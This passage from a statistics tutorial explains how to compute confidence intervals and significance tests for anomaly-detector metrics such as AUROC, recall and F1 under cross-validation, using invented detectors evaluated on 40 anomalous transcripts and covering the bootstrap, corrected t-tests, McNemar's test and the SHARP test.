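A 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives 0.903 to 0.997 for A. For a single fold, the same calculation gives 0.84 to 1.06, even though an AUROC can't exceed 1. The usual fix is to calculate the interval for the log-odds, ln(θ / (1 − θ)), and convert its ends back to AUROCs. The standard error of the log-odds is SE / (θ(1 − θ)). This method gives 0.88 to 0.98 for all 40 anomalies and 0.67 to 0.99 for one fold.

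The formula can be inaccurate when the scores have an unusual distribution. The invented detectors C and D both have an AUROC of 0.80, so with 40 anomalies and 3,960 normal cases the formula gives a standard error of 0.042 for each. The correct standard errors are 0.048 for C and 0.019 for D. Each of D's anomalies outranks at least 60% of normal cases, so the measured AUROC changes little with which anomalies end up in the test. It changes more for C, whose anomalies outrank anywhere from 0% to 100% of normal cases.

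An evaluator who has all the scores can avoid this problem by using the shares themselves. A method that Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published in 1988 divides the variance of the anomalies' shares by the number of anomalies. It then does the same for the normal cases, using the share of anomalies that outrank each one, and adds the two results.

### An interval for the share of anomalies caught

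Detector A catches 32 of 40 anomalies at its threshold. The textbook standard error for a proportion p out of n cases is √(p(1 − p) / n), or 0.063 here, which gives a 95% interval of 68% to 92%. This method is unreliable for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. If a detector caught all 8 anomalies in a fold, the standard error would be zero and the interval would be 100% to 100%.

The Wilson interval asks which true rates are compatible with the result. It contains every rate r for which the observed proportion is within 1.96 standard errors of r, with the standard error calculated from r instead of from the observed proportion. Solving for r, with z = 1.96, gives

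[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The interval for 32 out of 40 is 65.2% to 89.5%. For 8 out of 8, it is 68% to 100%, which is much more believable than a rate of exactly 100%. A's false positive rate, 79 out of 3,960, has an interval of 1.6% to 2.5%.

The Wilson interval is suitable when the evaluator fixed the threshold before looking at the test anomalies and the cases are independent. If the 40 anomalies were ten prompts with four paraphrases each, and the detector nearly always gave all four versions of a prompt the same result, the evidence would be closer to 8 out of 10, with an interval of 49% to 94%.

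An interval doesn't correct for unrepresentative anomalies. If a red team staged all 40, the interval describes how well A would do on more anomalies from the same red team.

### The bootstrap

F1, average precision and partial AUROC have no equally simple formula. The bootstrap works for all of them by treating the test set as a stand-in for the population and drawing new test sets from it. For a trained detector with saved scores, the steps are:

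1. Draw 40 anomalies at random from the 40 in the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Draw 3,960 normal transcripts from the 3,960 in the same way.
3. Calculate the metric on the new test set.
4. Repeat the first three steps a few thousand times.
5. Take the standard deviation of the results as the standard error, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval.

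Drawing cases separately within each class keeps the prevalence at 1% and prevents test sets with no anomalies. For detector A's F1 of 0.42, the standard error would be about 0.036 and the interval roughly 0.35 to 0.49. False alarms contribute nearly as much to that uncertainty as missed anomalies do, so adding normal cases reduces the uncertainty in F1 more than in AUROC.

The evaluator should draw whole units, such as a task with all its rows or a prompt with all its paraphrases. If the 40 anomalies were ten groups of four near-copies, the standard error of AUROC would be about 0.048, twice what the formula gives for 40 independent anomalies.

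Any step that used the test data has to be part of the loop. If the evaluator set a threshold at the top 1% of the normal test cases, they have to set it again for each new test set. Otherwise the interval will leave out the uncertainty in the threshold.

With cross-validation, an anomaly's score can be compared only with scores from the same fold. The evaluator can therefore calculate, for each anomaly, the share of normal cases in its fold that it outranks. When the folds are equal in size, the average of the 40 shares equals the average of the five AUROCs, so resampling the shares gives an interval without comparing scores across folds. This interval leaves out the small amount of uncertainty that comes from the normal cases.

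The bootstrap can only redraw cases that are already in the sample. If all 8 anomalies in a test outrank every normal case, they will also do so in every redrawn test set, and the interval will be 1 to 1. The Hanley-McNeil formula also gives a standard error of zero in this case. It is better to report that all 8 anomalies scored above every normal case in the test, with a Wilson interval of 68% to 100% for the share of such anomalies that would do so.

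Suppose instead that 7 of the 8 anomalies outrank every normal case and the eighth outranks only half of them. AUROC is then 0.94. About 34% of redrawn test sets leave out the eighth anomaly and have an AUROC of 1, and the interval is about 0.81 to 1. The width of that interval comes entirely from one transcript, and if the test had not included it, the evaluator would have reported a perfect score with no uncertainty.

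Small samples also make the bootstrap's standard error too low. For a simple proportion, it is about 11% too low on average with 5 anomalies and about 1% too low with 40. With 5 anomalies, there are also only 126 different sets of anomalies to draw.

### The spread across folds

Papers often report cross-validation results as a mean plus or minus the standard deviation over the folds. Suppose A's five AUROCs are 0.86, 0.94, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.99. Their mean is 0.95 and their standard deviation is 0.054, so the paper would report 0.95 ± 0.054.

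The standard deviation of 0.054 describes how much the result varies between folds, each of which has only 8 anomalies and a slightly different detector. It isn't the uncertainty of the mean. Splitting the same data into ten folds of 4 anomalies would raise the standard deviation to about 0.076, although the evaluator would know no less about the detector.

If the folds were independent, the standard error of the mean would be the standard deviation divided by √k, where k is the number of folds. Here that is 0.054 / √5 = 0.024, the same value the Hanley-McNeil formula gives. But five values are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Even if they were independent and normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.16.

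The folds aren't independent, either. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their cases, so a misleading anomaly in the shared part can harm both detectors. Each fold also provides test cases for one detector and training cases for the other four.

Yousef (2019), in *Estimating the Standard Error of Cross-Validation-Based Estimators of Classification Rules Performance*, works out the resulting bias for error rates. Let v be the variance of one fold's error rate and γ the covariance between two folds. The variance of the mean is

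v/k + (k − 1)γ/k.

The sample variance of the k values is v − γ on average, so dividing it by k gives (v − γ)/k, which is too low by exactly γ. If the same reasoning held for A's AUROCs and the correlation between folds were 0.1, the true standard error would be 0.028 and the estimate would be about 0.023.

Yousef expected this bias to shrink as datasets grow, and in his simulations it did. He also tried a more principled estimator of the standard error of a cross-validated AUROC, but to his surprise the simple methods did better. Dividing by √k is therefore not always bad in practice, but an evaluator can't tell from the five values when it is.

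Repeating cross-validation makes the mistake much worse. Twenty repeats of five folds produce 100 AUROCs, and dividing 0.054 by √100 gives 0.005. The evaluator could make this figure as small as they like by running more repeats, even though every repeat uses the same 40 anomalies.

### Why one run cannot reveal its own variance

*No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves that no formula for estimating the variance of a k-fold result is unbiased for every distribution of data. The proof covers metrics that average an error over cases, such as the error rate.

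Suppose there are N cases in folds of s cases each. Let each case's error have mean μ and variance σ². Two errors in the same fold have covariance ω because the same trained model made both predictions. Two errors in different folds have covariance γ. The variance of the average error is then

[σ² + (s − 1)ω + (N − s)γ] / N.

The evaluator sees only the errors. Bengio and Grandvalet show that an unbiased estimator could use only squares of errors and products of two errors. On average, the square of an error is σ² + μ², the product of two errors in the same fold is ω + μ², and the product of two errors in different folds is γ + μ². Giving these three quantities weights a, b and c produces an estimate that averages

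aσ² + bω + cγ + (a + b + c)μ².

To match the true variance, the weights must be a = 1/N, b = (s − 1)/N and c = (N − s)/N, which add up to 1. But they must also add up to 0, because μ² doesn't appear in the true variance, so no weights can match it.

Anything that raises all the errors by the same amount also raises their average, but it doesn't change the differences between them, which are all that one run can show. Repeating the run on the same data doesn't help, because the repeats aren't independent.

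In an earlier conference version, Bengio and Grandvalet measured how large the covariances can be, using ten-fold cross-validation on linear regression with 30 input features. On well-behaved data, γ contributed a lot to the variance in small samples but little in large ones. When 5% of the cases were outliers, γ contributed about as much as σ², even with 20 training cases per feature. Activation probes usually have far fewer training cases than features.

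Despite the theorem, an estimator can still be useful if it has a small bias, is unbiased for a restricted set of problems, or uses information from outside a single run. Fuchs and colleagues found an unbiased estimator of the variance for a procedure that averages over every possible split into training and test cases. It requires the dataset to be at least twice the size of the training set plus two cases, which is enough for two experiments with no cases in common. In the invented evaluation, the unbiased estimate would therefore apply only to a detector trained on at most 1,999 of the 4,000 transcripts, with about 20 anomalies instead of 32.

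### Two intervals with different targets

The simplest interval for a cross-validated error rate ignores the folds. It is the mean of all N errors plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the errors divided by √N. Two papers assess this interval very differently.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, call this the naive interval and show that it can be much too narrow. In one simulation, they trained a logistic regression on 90 cases with 1,000 features, only four of which were useful. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the 10% target. This setup is much like training a probe on a few dozen anomalies and thousands of activations.

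Their remedy is nested cross-validation, used here to estimate uncertainty rather than to choose settings. The evaluator holds out one fold, runs a complete cross-validation on the others, and compares that estimate with the error on the held-out fold. The average squared gap, minus the part due to noise in the held-out fold, estimates how far off cross-validation tends to be. The extra training runs provide information that the errors from a single ordinary cross-validation don't contain. In many of their simulations, the intervals contained the true error about as often as they should.

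Nested cross-validation would be hard to use with 40 anomalies. Each held-out fold has only 8, so most of the squared gap is noise, and the evaluator has to subtract one large, uncertain number from another. Averaging over many random divisions into folds makes the result more stable but requires training many more detectors. Bates and colleagues consider errors that are averaged over individual cases, so the method suits recall better than AUROC.

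Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, prove that intervals of nearly the naive form are correct in large samples for the average true error of the k models trained in the run. Bates and colleagues wanted to cover the average error over all the training sets that could have occurred. If this run's five probes happened to turn out unusually well, an interval for the training method has to allow for worse ones, while an interval for those five probes does not.

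The proof also requires the training method to be stable, meaning that replacing one training case hardly changes the trained model's errors. Stability is plausible for a simple model with thousands of cases but doubtful for a probe with 32 training anomalies, where replacing one could noticeably change the result. Bates and colleagues similarly object that stability may fail with small samples or many features. Bayle and colleagues also credit Erin LeDell and co-authors with earlier large-sample intervals for cross-validated AUROC, which are valid under stricter conditions.

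An operator wants to know the performance of the final detector, trained on all the data, and neither target is quite that. For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, Bates and colleagues prove that once the input features are fixed, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the final model's true error. In that setting, an operator needs fresh test cases to learn whether the final model turned out better or worse than usual, because cross-validation gives no information about it.

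### What repeating cross-validation achieves

An evaluator can repeat cross-validation with different random folds and average the results. According to O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, the variance of that average is

sampling variance + split noise / R,

where R is the number of repeats. Split noise comes from the random assignment of cases to folds, and sampling variance comes from the particular data that the evaluator collected. Repeats reduce only split noise, so no number of them can remove the uncertainty that comes from having 40 anomalies.

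O'Connell and Speiser account for each case's effect on the result both when it is tested and through the models it helps train. For AUROC, testing contributes the same two variance terms as in DeLong's method. Training adds an amount that can be positive or negative. It could be negative if, for example, the anomalies hardest to detect are also the most useful to train on. A fixed-detector interval can therefore be too wide or too narrow for judging a training method.

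Their theory also explains why averaging AUROC within folds loses so little precision, even though with five folds it uses only a fifth of the possible pairs of anomalies and normal cases. If the five AUROCs were independent, each with the Hanley-McNeil standard error, their average would have a standard error of 0.02408, compared with 0.02407 for a fixed detector evaluated on all the pairs. The extra noise from the missing pairs is too small to matter in large samples, though it grows with the number of folds. These results come from large-sample approximations, and the terms they leave out could matter with 40 anomalies.

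Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) are more positive about repeats in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*. They define sample gain as how many times larger a single test set would have to be to match the precision of cross-validation. Each split held out a random 20% of the data for testing. After 200 splits in a simulation, the gain was about 5 for ridge regression, 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a method that used random features. On medical images and Yelp reviews, the gain was up to about 11 after 20 splits.

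A gain of 5 is what one would expect from testing on all the data instead of a fifth of it. Gains above 5 come from averaging over models that make different mistakes. Eve and colleagues approximate the gain from K splits as

K / (1 + (K − 1)ω),

where ω, which they call redundancy, is the correlation between two models' errors on the same cases multiplied by the share of data in each test set. (It is unrelated to the covariance ω in Bengio and Grandvalet's proof.) If the models make identical errors, ω is 0.2 and 20 splits give a gain of about 4.2. If the correlation is 0.4, ω is 0.08 and the gain is 7.9.

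This fits O'Connell and Speiser's theory, because split noise is large when the trained model changes a lot between splits. Repeats are therefore most useful for unstable detectors. Eve and colleagues suggest estimating ω after three to five splits and stopping if it is high. They can't calculate ω directly for AUROC, because AUROC doesn't break down into one error per case.

Eve and colleagues subtract each trained model's true performance before measuring the noise, so the sample gain leaves out how much that performance varies between training sets. A researcher judging a training method needs to know that variation too. Their baseline is also a single split, so an evaluator who already runs five folds, and has therefore tested every case once, would gain less from repeats than the headline figures suggest.

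For a probe, repeating cross-validation ten or twenty times with different random folds takes little compute and is worth doing. The evaluator can report how much the average AUROC changes between repeats, which shows how sensitive it is to the choice of folds. This spread doesn't measure how much the AUROC would vary with new data, so it can't be used as a standard error for that purpose.

Another option is to bootstrap the entire procedure, retraining the detector on each redrawn dataset, so that the interval reflects some of the variation between training sets. All copies of a case must then go in the same fold. Each redrawn dataset contains about 25 of the 40 anomalies, so the retrained detectors tend to be slightly worse than the original.

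### How well validation predicted test results

Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026) generated their own data in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, so they could measure the errors directly. They ran five-fold cross-validation on training sets with 0.5% anomalies, retrained each detector on the whole training set, and tested it on 40,960 new cases. With so many test cases, the test AUROC was very close to the true value.

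Each range below contains 95% of the differences, in percentage points, between the test AUROC and the cross-validated one for data with ten features. A negative figure means cross-validation overestimated the AUROC. The ideal detector uses the true distributions of both classes and needs no training. The nearest-neighbour detector learns only from normal cases, and the support vector machine (SVM) learns from labelled cases of both classes.

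| Anomalies in training set | Ideal detector | Nearest neighbours | SVM | Detector with the best validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.0 to 5.8 | −4.4 to 12.2 | −46.9 to 18.6 | −13.1 to 1.5 |
| 10 | −1.0 to 2.9 | −3.0 to 6.8 | −20.3 to 18.0 | −9.4 to 2.4 |
| 25 | −0.8 to 1.5 | −2.4 to 3.6 | −3.9 to 6.8 | −4.1 to 1.5 |
| 50 | −0.7 to 1.0 | −1.8 to 3.0 | −2.1 to 4.1 | −2.2 to 2.1 |

The ideal detector's errors come only from sampling noise in the validation cases. The nearest-neighbour detector has larger errors, mostly because its AUROC is lower, at about 0.97 instead of 0.99. For an AUROC of 0.97, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives about ±10 points with 5 anomalies and ±3 with 50, which is enough to account for all of the nearest-neighbour detector's errors.

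The SVM's training was also unstable. With 5 anomalies, its test AUROC ranged from 35.5% to 92.2% between simulations, and almost all of that variation came from the training data. With 50, the range was 94.8% to 97.5%, which is narrower than the sampling noise in a validation score from 50 anomalies. If A behaved like this SVM, retraining would add little to its standard error of 0.024. A probe with thousands of inputs, rather than the SVM's ten, could be much less stable.

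Choosing the detector with the best validation score made the error in that score lopsided. With 5 anomalies, the chosen detector could do 13.1 points worse than its validation score but only 1.5 points better. An ordinary interval around the score would miss this because it doesn't account for how the detector was chosen. Wheat and colleagues also found that validation predicted the share of missed anomalies much less accurately than it predicted AUROC, and they advise caution with estimates of that share.

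### Reporting the interval

A reader needs to know how the evaluator calculated the interval, how many anomalies were in the test, and whether the calculation involved resampling or retraining. For detector A, assuming that its threshold did not depend on the test anomalies, the evaluator could write:

"In stratified five-fold cross-validation with 40 anomalous and 3,960 normal transcripts, detector A had a mean AUROC of 0.95 (95% interval 0.88 to 0.98, using the Hanley-McNeil standard error on the log-odds scale). It caught 32 of the 40 anomalies (80%, 95% Wilson interval 65.2% to 89.5%). The intervals include variation from the choice of test transcripts but not from retraining the detector on new data."

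In a table, the AUROC would look like this:

| Detector | AUROC | 95% interval | Method | Anomalies | Resampled | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, mean of five folds | 0.88 to 0.98 | Hanley-McNeil, log-odds scale | 40 | Nothing | Once per fold; variation from new training data not in the interval |

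## Deciding whether one detector is better than another

Detector B's AUROC of 0.935 has a 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.97, calculated the same way as A's 0.88 to 0.98. The intervals overlap almost completely, but that doesn't show that the detectors are equally good. The width of each interval comes mostly from chance in which 40 anomalies were in the test, and both detectors were tested on the same 40. If those anomalies were unusually hard to detect, both AUROCs would be too low, but the difference between them might hardly change.

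### Comparing on the same cases

The variance of the difference between two estimates is

SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r·SE(A)·SE(B),

where r is the correlation between them. A's standard error is 0.024 and B's is 0.027. If the evaluator tested each detector on its own set of 40 anomalies, r would be zero and the difference would have a standard error of 0.036. On shared cases, a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it to 0.012.

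Even with separate test sets, whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor guide to whether the detectors differ. If two independent estimates have equal standard errors and their 95% intervals just touch, the p-value for the difference, meaning the probability of a gap at least this large if the detectors were equally good, is about 0.006. This is well below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant.

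A paired comparison measures the difference between two detectors on the same cases. In cross-validation, both detectors should also train on the same folds. Bates and colleagues cite earlier work showing that comparing two models by cross-validation is, in some sense, statistically easier than estimating the error of either one.

### A t-test on the fold differences

Suppose detector A's AUROC minus detector B's is 0.022, 0.008, 0.025, 0.002 and 0.018 in the five folds. The mean difference is 0.015 and the standard deviation is 0.0097. A's AUROC varies much more, from 0.86 to 0.99, but B's rises and falls with it.

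The ordinary paired t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error, 0.0097 / √5 = 0.0043, which gives t = 3.5. Five differences leave four degrees of freedom, so the p-value is about 0.03 and the 95% interval is 0.003 to 0.027. An evaluator who compared the two sets of AUROCs without pairing them would get a standard error of 0.036 and t = 0.4.

The paired t-test assumes that the five differences are independent, which they aren't, because the folds share training data. If any two differences have correlation ρ, the bias that Yousef worked out for error rates applies here too. For k differences with a sample variance of s², correcting for it gives

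variance of the mean = s² × (1/k + ρ/(1 − ρ)).

The ordinary test leaves out the second term. In *Inference for the Generalization Error*, Nadeau and Bengio estimate it by setting ρ equal to the share of the data held out for testing. The term then becomes n_test / n_train, the number of test cases divided by the number of training cases.

| | Ordinary t-test | Corrected t-test |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of s² | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/5 + 800/3,200 = 0.45 |
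| Standard error | 0.0043 | 0.0065 |
| t | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| p-value | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 95% interval for A minus B | 0.003 to 0.027 | −0.003 to 0.033 |

The correction makes the standard error 1.5 times as large, and A's lead is no longer significant.

The value of ρ rests on the assumption that a detector's error on a test case depends only on that case and the size of the training set, not on which cases the training set contains. Nadeau and Bengio used repeated random splits, whose test sets overlap, and under this assumption the overlap is the only source of correlation. The test sets in five-fold cross-validation don't overlap, so the same assumption would make ρ zero. For a single run of five folds, the correction is best seen as a rule of thumb that allows for some correlation through the training data.

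A's lead would be significant if the true correlation were below about 0.10, but the correction assumes 0.20. One run of cross-validation can't show which value is closer to the truth.

Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on samples of 300 cases from a letter-recognition dataset. They compared a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier that they weakened to perform about as well. The uncorrected test on repeated splits found a difference far more than the intended 10% of the time. The corrected test's rate was usually close to 10% or slightly below.

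Repeating cross-validation with new folds gives a better estimate of the spread. Suppose 20 repeats produced 100 differences with the same mean and standard deviation as the original five. The ordinary t would rise to 15, which is far too high for 40 anomalies. The corrected t would rise only to 3.0, because repeats shrink 1/k but leave n_test / n_train unchanged. Even the corrected t would be significant, so an evaluator should fix the number of repeats in advance instead of adding more until the p-value is low enough.

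### Detectors that are already trained

If A and B were trained before the evaluation and the 4,000 transcripts served only as test cases, the evaluator would have no folds to correct for and could use a paired test on individual transcripts. The result would apply only to these two trained detectors and might not hold if they were retrained on other data.

DeLong's test compares the AUROCs of two detectors. For each anomaly, the evaluator calculates the share of normal transcripts that detector A ranks below it and subtracts the same share for detector B. The average of these 40 differences, one per anomaly, is the difference in AUROC, here 0.015. If their standard deviation is 0.06, the standard error is 0.06 / √40 = 0.0095. The full test adds a small term for the normal transcripts. Without that term, the difference in AUROC is 1.6 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.11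 and a 95% confidence interval of about −0.004 to 0.034.

The paired bootstrap works for metrics whose uncertainty has no convenient formula, such as F1, average precision or the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. It works like the bootstrap for one detector, except that the evaluator scores both detectors on each redrawn test set and records the difference in the metric. The middle 95% of these differences gives a 95% confidence interval. Redrawing the cases separately for each detector would throw away the pairing.

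McNemar's test compares two detectors' decisions at fixed thresholds. A catches 32 of the 40 anomalies and B catches 29. The comparison is fair only if both detectors flag about the same share of normal transcripts. Suppose they do, and the anomalies they catch overlap as follows.

| | B catches it | B misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches it | 27 | 5 | 32 |
| A misses it | 2 | 6 | 8 |
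| Total | 29 | 11 | 40 |

The detectors agree on 33 of the anomalies, so only the 7 discordant ones, which one detector catches and the other misses, help to show which is better. If A and B were equally good, each of the 7 would be equally likely to favour either detector, and the probability of A catching five or more of them would be 29/128. Doubling this, because B could equally have been ahead, gives a p-value of 0.45.

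With so few discordant cases, the test can detect only a very lopsided result. A 6 to 1 split would have a p-value of 0.125, and only a 7 to 0 split would be significant. With five or fewer discordant cases, no split would be significant.

A's recall is 7.5 percentage points higher than B's, with an approximate 95% interval of −5 to 20 points for the difference. So A could be much better than B at this threshold or somewhat worse.

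### How many anomalies a comparison needs

An evaluator can estimate in advance how many anomalies McNemar's test would need. Let d be the true difference between the two recalls and q the share of anomalies that are discordant. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the number of anomalies is about

[1.96√q + 0.84√(q − d²)]² / d².

Suppose 10% of anomalies are caught only by the better detector and 5% only by the other. Then 15% are discordant, and the detection rates differ by 5 percentage points. The formula shows that detecting this difference requires about 470 anomalies.

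| Difference in recall | Discordant anomalies | Anomalies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 15% | 115 |
| 7.5 points | 17.5% | 240 |
| 5 points | 10% | 310 |
| 5 points | 15% | 470 |
| 5 points | 25% | 780 |
| 2 points | 15% | 2,940 |

The second row matches the result for A and B. If the true difference is as large as the measured one, 40 anomalies would give a significant result at most about one time in five.

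Testing both detectors on the same anomalies still saves a lot of work. With a different set for each, the evaluator would need about 1,090 anomalies per detector to distinguish a recall of 80% from one of 75%.

Comparing detectors by AUROC takes fewer anomalies than comparing them by recall, because AUROC uses the whole ranking instead of one decision per case. With the standard deviation of 0.06 assumed for DeLong's test, about 125 anomalies would give an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC difference of 0.015. But an operator who runs the detector at one threshold may care more about recall there, and a significant difference in AUROC doesn't guarantee a difference in that recall.

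### Invalid tests in published research

Researchers have known for decades that cross-validation folds aren't independent, but many still use tests that assume they are. To find out how many, Zeng, Li and colleagues searched journals with an impact factor of at least 15 for studies from June 2020 to June 2025 that used cross-validation (*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, preprint, May 2026). Of the 2,400 studies they found, 1,875 compared models, and 1,008 of those reported no clear test or confidence interval for the comparison.

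They also excluded studies with unclear or unsuitable procedures and those that gave only intervals, which left 210. Of these, 204 (97%) used a test that ignores the dependence between folds, most often the paired t-test or the Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks instead of averages. The share didn't fall over the five years, and it was no lower in journals with stricter policies or in studies that shared their data and code.

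The 97% applies only to studies that described their tests clearly, which were about a ninth of those that compared models. Zeng and colleagues also note that an invalid test doesn't make a finding false, because a large difference may still be significant under a valid test.

To measure how often these tests wrongly find a difference, they created comparisons with no true winner. They drew a sample from a real dataset, made two copies, and shuffled the same share of the labels at random in each. They then trained the same algorithm on each copy and evaluated both models against the original labels. Neither copy should give better results on average, so a test at the 5% level should find a difference at most 5% of the time. They ran 420 scenarios with four datasets, samples of 100 to 2,000 cases, different amounts of shuffling and three ways of choosing the model's settings.

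With one run of ten-fold cross-validation, the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test found a difference in about 19% of comparisons on average. With 30 repeats they found a difference in 77%, and the rate approached 100% as repeats increased. Any two finite training sets produce slightly different models. With enough repeats, a test that treats every result as new evidence will detect that small difference, which doesn't mean that one method is better than the other.

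DeLong's test did no better when applied to predictions from cross-validation. On a dataset of forest types, its false-positive rate was 21% with one run and 77% with 30 repeats, compared with 13% and 72% for the paired t-test. McNemar's test also assumes independent cases, so the same concern applies if the catches of A and B come from five folds. This hardly matters in the invented evaluation, where the p-value of 0.45 is far from significant.

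Resampling the fold differences can make the t-test more misleading. In one version that Zeng and colleagues tested, the evaluator draws 1,000 values from the fold differences and runs a t-test on them as if they were 1,000 independent results. For A and B, this would raise t from 3.5 to about 55 without any new data.

### The SHARP test

Zeng and colleagues propose a test that estimates the correlation from the data instead of assuming a value. They call it SHARP, for Split-HAlf RePeated. An evaluator would run it as follows:

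1. Divide the data at random into two halves with no cases in common.
2. Run k-fold cross-validation separately in each half, using the same folds for both detectors.
3. Average the fold differences in each half, which gives one number per half.
4. Repeat with new random halves, for example 60 times with five folds.
5. Estimate the variance of these numbers and the correlation between numbers from different repeats.
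6. Divide the overall average by its standard error.

The two numbers from one repeat are independent because the halves share no cases. Numbers from different repeats are correlated because their halves overlap. Independent numbers differ from each other more than correlated ones do, so comparing the two kinds of gap reveals the correlation. With J repeats, a variance of σ² for each number and a correlation of ρ between repeats, the overall average has variance

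σ² × (1/(2J) + ρ(J − 1)/J).

More repeats shrink the first term towards zero, but the second term approaches σ²ρ, so an evaluator can't produce a significant result just by repeating the procedure. In the last step, Zeng and colleagues estimate σ² and ρ on the assumption that the detectors are equally good. This method controlled false positives better in their simulations than the others they tried.

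They compared SHARP with 12 other tests. The table gives the results for the most relevant ones.

| Test | Treatment of the dependence between folds | False positives at the 5% level | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Assumes no dependence | 19% on average, 77% with 30 repeats | Not meaningful |
| Corrected t-test | Assumes the correlation equals the share held out | Clearly above 5% in 19% of scenarios with five folds and 44% with ten | Similar to SHARP or slightly lower |
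| 5×2 t-test | Repeats two-fold cross-validation five times | Controlled | 27.8 points below SHARP |
| Empirical test | Uses the share of fold differences that favour each model | Controlled | Lowest of the tests that allow for dependence |
| SHARP | Estimates the correlation from independent halves | Controlled in nearly all scenarios | Highest |

The 5×2 test has low power because it estimates the difference between the models from only one of its ten folds. The corrected t-test did better in a different simulation by the same researchers, controlling false positives and matching SHARP's power. SHARP's 95% intervals contained the true difference about 96% of the time.

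The researchers who designed SHARP also produced the benchmark, and none of its four datasets resembles a test of a safety monitor. Two tasks were to predict a number, one was to sort digits into ten equally common classes, and one was to distinguish two almost equally large groups of forest types. Zeng and colleagues left out samples of 100 digits because, after halving the data, they couldn't guarantee that every digit would appear in every test fold. When anomalies are rare, it is similarly difficult to guarantee that every test fold contains one.

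In the invented evaluation, each half would contain 20 anomalies. With five folds, each detector would train on 16 anomalies and be tested on 4, whereas ordinary five-fold cross-validation would train it on 32. This could change which detector performs better, since a probe that needs many labelled examples might do worse than an outlier model when there are 16 training anomalies but better when there are 32. With 60 repeats, the evaluator would also have to train 1,200 detectors.

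Zeng and colleagues acknowledge the problem with halving and recommend the corrected t-test as a reasonable alternative for small samples. The corrected t-test is probably the better choice for 40 anomalies.

Nadeau and Bengio had already proposed a related method that runs cross-validation on separate halves of the data. They used the halves only to estimate the variance and estimated the difference itself using larger training sets. Smaller training sets should give more variable results, so they expected the method to be cautious. According to Bates and colleagues, it is typically much too cautious.

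### Two detectors that are nearly the same

Comparisons often involve two versions of one detector, such as the same probe with slightly different settings. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) prove in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* that confidence intervals for such comparisons can be too narrow even when each model's own interval is correct.

One study used simulations to compare two versions of the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The strength of a penalty controls how many weights become zero, and the two models' penalties differed slightly. Only 4 of the 10 features were useful. Cross-validation intervals worked well for one model's error but contained the true difference between the two models' errors much less often than they should have. Larger samples usually fix this sort of problem, but here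 it persisted in samples of up to 100,000 cases.

Two almost identical models make almost the same errors on each test case. Pairing helps because subtracting one model's errors from the other's cancels most of the noise from the choice of test cases. The remaining noise depends more heavily on which cases were in the training set, and standard confidence intervals are valid only if the variation due to the training set is negligible.

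The formal condition uses the ratio

n × γ / σ²,

where n is the number of training cases, γ measures how much the result for a test case changes when one training case is replaced, and σ² is the variance of the result across test cases. The ratio must approach zero as n grows. For a single lasso model it does, because γ shrinks quickly while σ² stays roughly constant. For the difference between two lasso models, σ² shrinks too, in proportion to 1/n². In the simulations, γ shrank only a little faster, in proportion to 1/(n²√n), so the ratio grew like √n.

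The same comparison was stable for ridge regression, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, and for a close relative of the lasso when every feature was useful. The theorems cover only the lasso and that relative, with squared error as the metric, so they don't show that comparisons of AUROC between probes are unstable. Still, even if two sparse probes (ones that use only a few of the model's activations) are each stable, an evaluator shouldn't assume that the comparison between them is reliable.

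Bayle, Janson and Mackey also offer an interval that avoids the problem. The evaluator calculates a 97.5% interval for each detector. The lower limit for the difference is the bottom of A's interval minus the top of B's, and the upper limit is the top of A's minus the bottom of B's. In large samples, the resulting interval contains the true difference at least 95% of the time if both original intervals are valid. For A and B, it would run from about −0.12 to 0.14. It is so wide because the method gets no benefit from pairing, and it would rarely help anyone choose between two similar detectors.

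### Picking the best of many

Reporting the best of many detectors inflates its AUROC, just as choosing the best of ten layers inflates recall. If ten detectors all have a true AUROC of 0.935 and the errors in their measured AUROCs have a correlation of 0.9, the highest measured AUROC will be about 0.013 too high on average, which is nearly as large as A's lead over B. With independent errors, it would be about 0.04 too high.

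The p-values need adjusting when an evaluator makes several comparisons. If one detector is compared with nine others that are equally good, and the nine tests are independent, there is a 37% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Comparing every pair among the ten takes 45 tests, which would produce about two false positives on average.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of nine comparisons would need a p-value below 0.0056. Holm's method controls the same overall error rate and is never less powerful. The evaluator compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next smallest with 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Either way, the requirement is hard to meet with 40 anomalies. McNemar's test can't give a p-value below 0.0056 with fewer than nine discordant anomalies, and with nine to twelve,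 all of them would have to favour the same detector.

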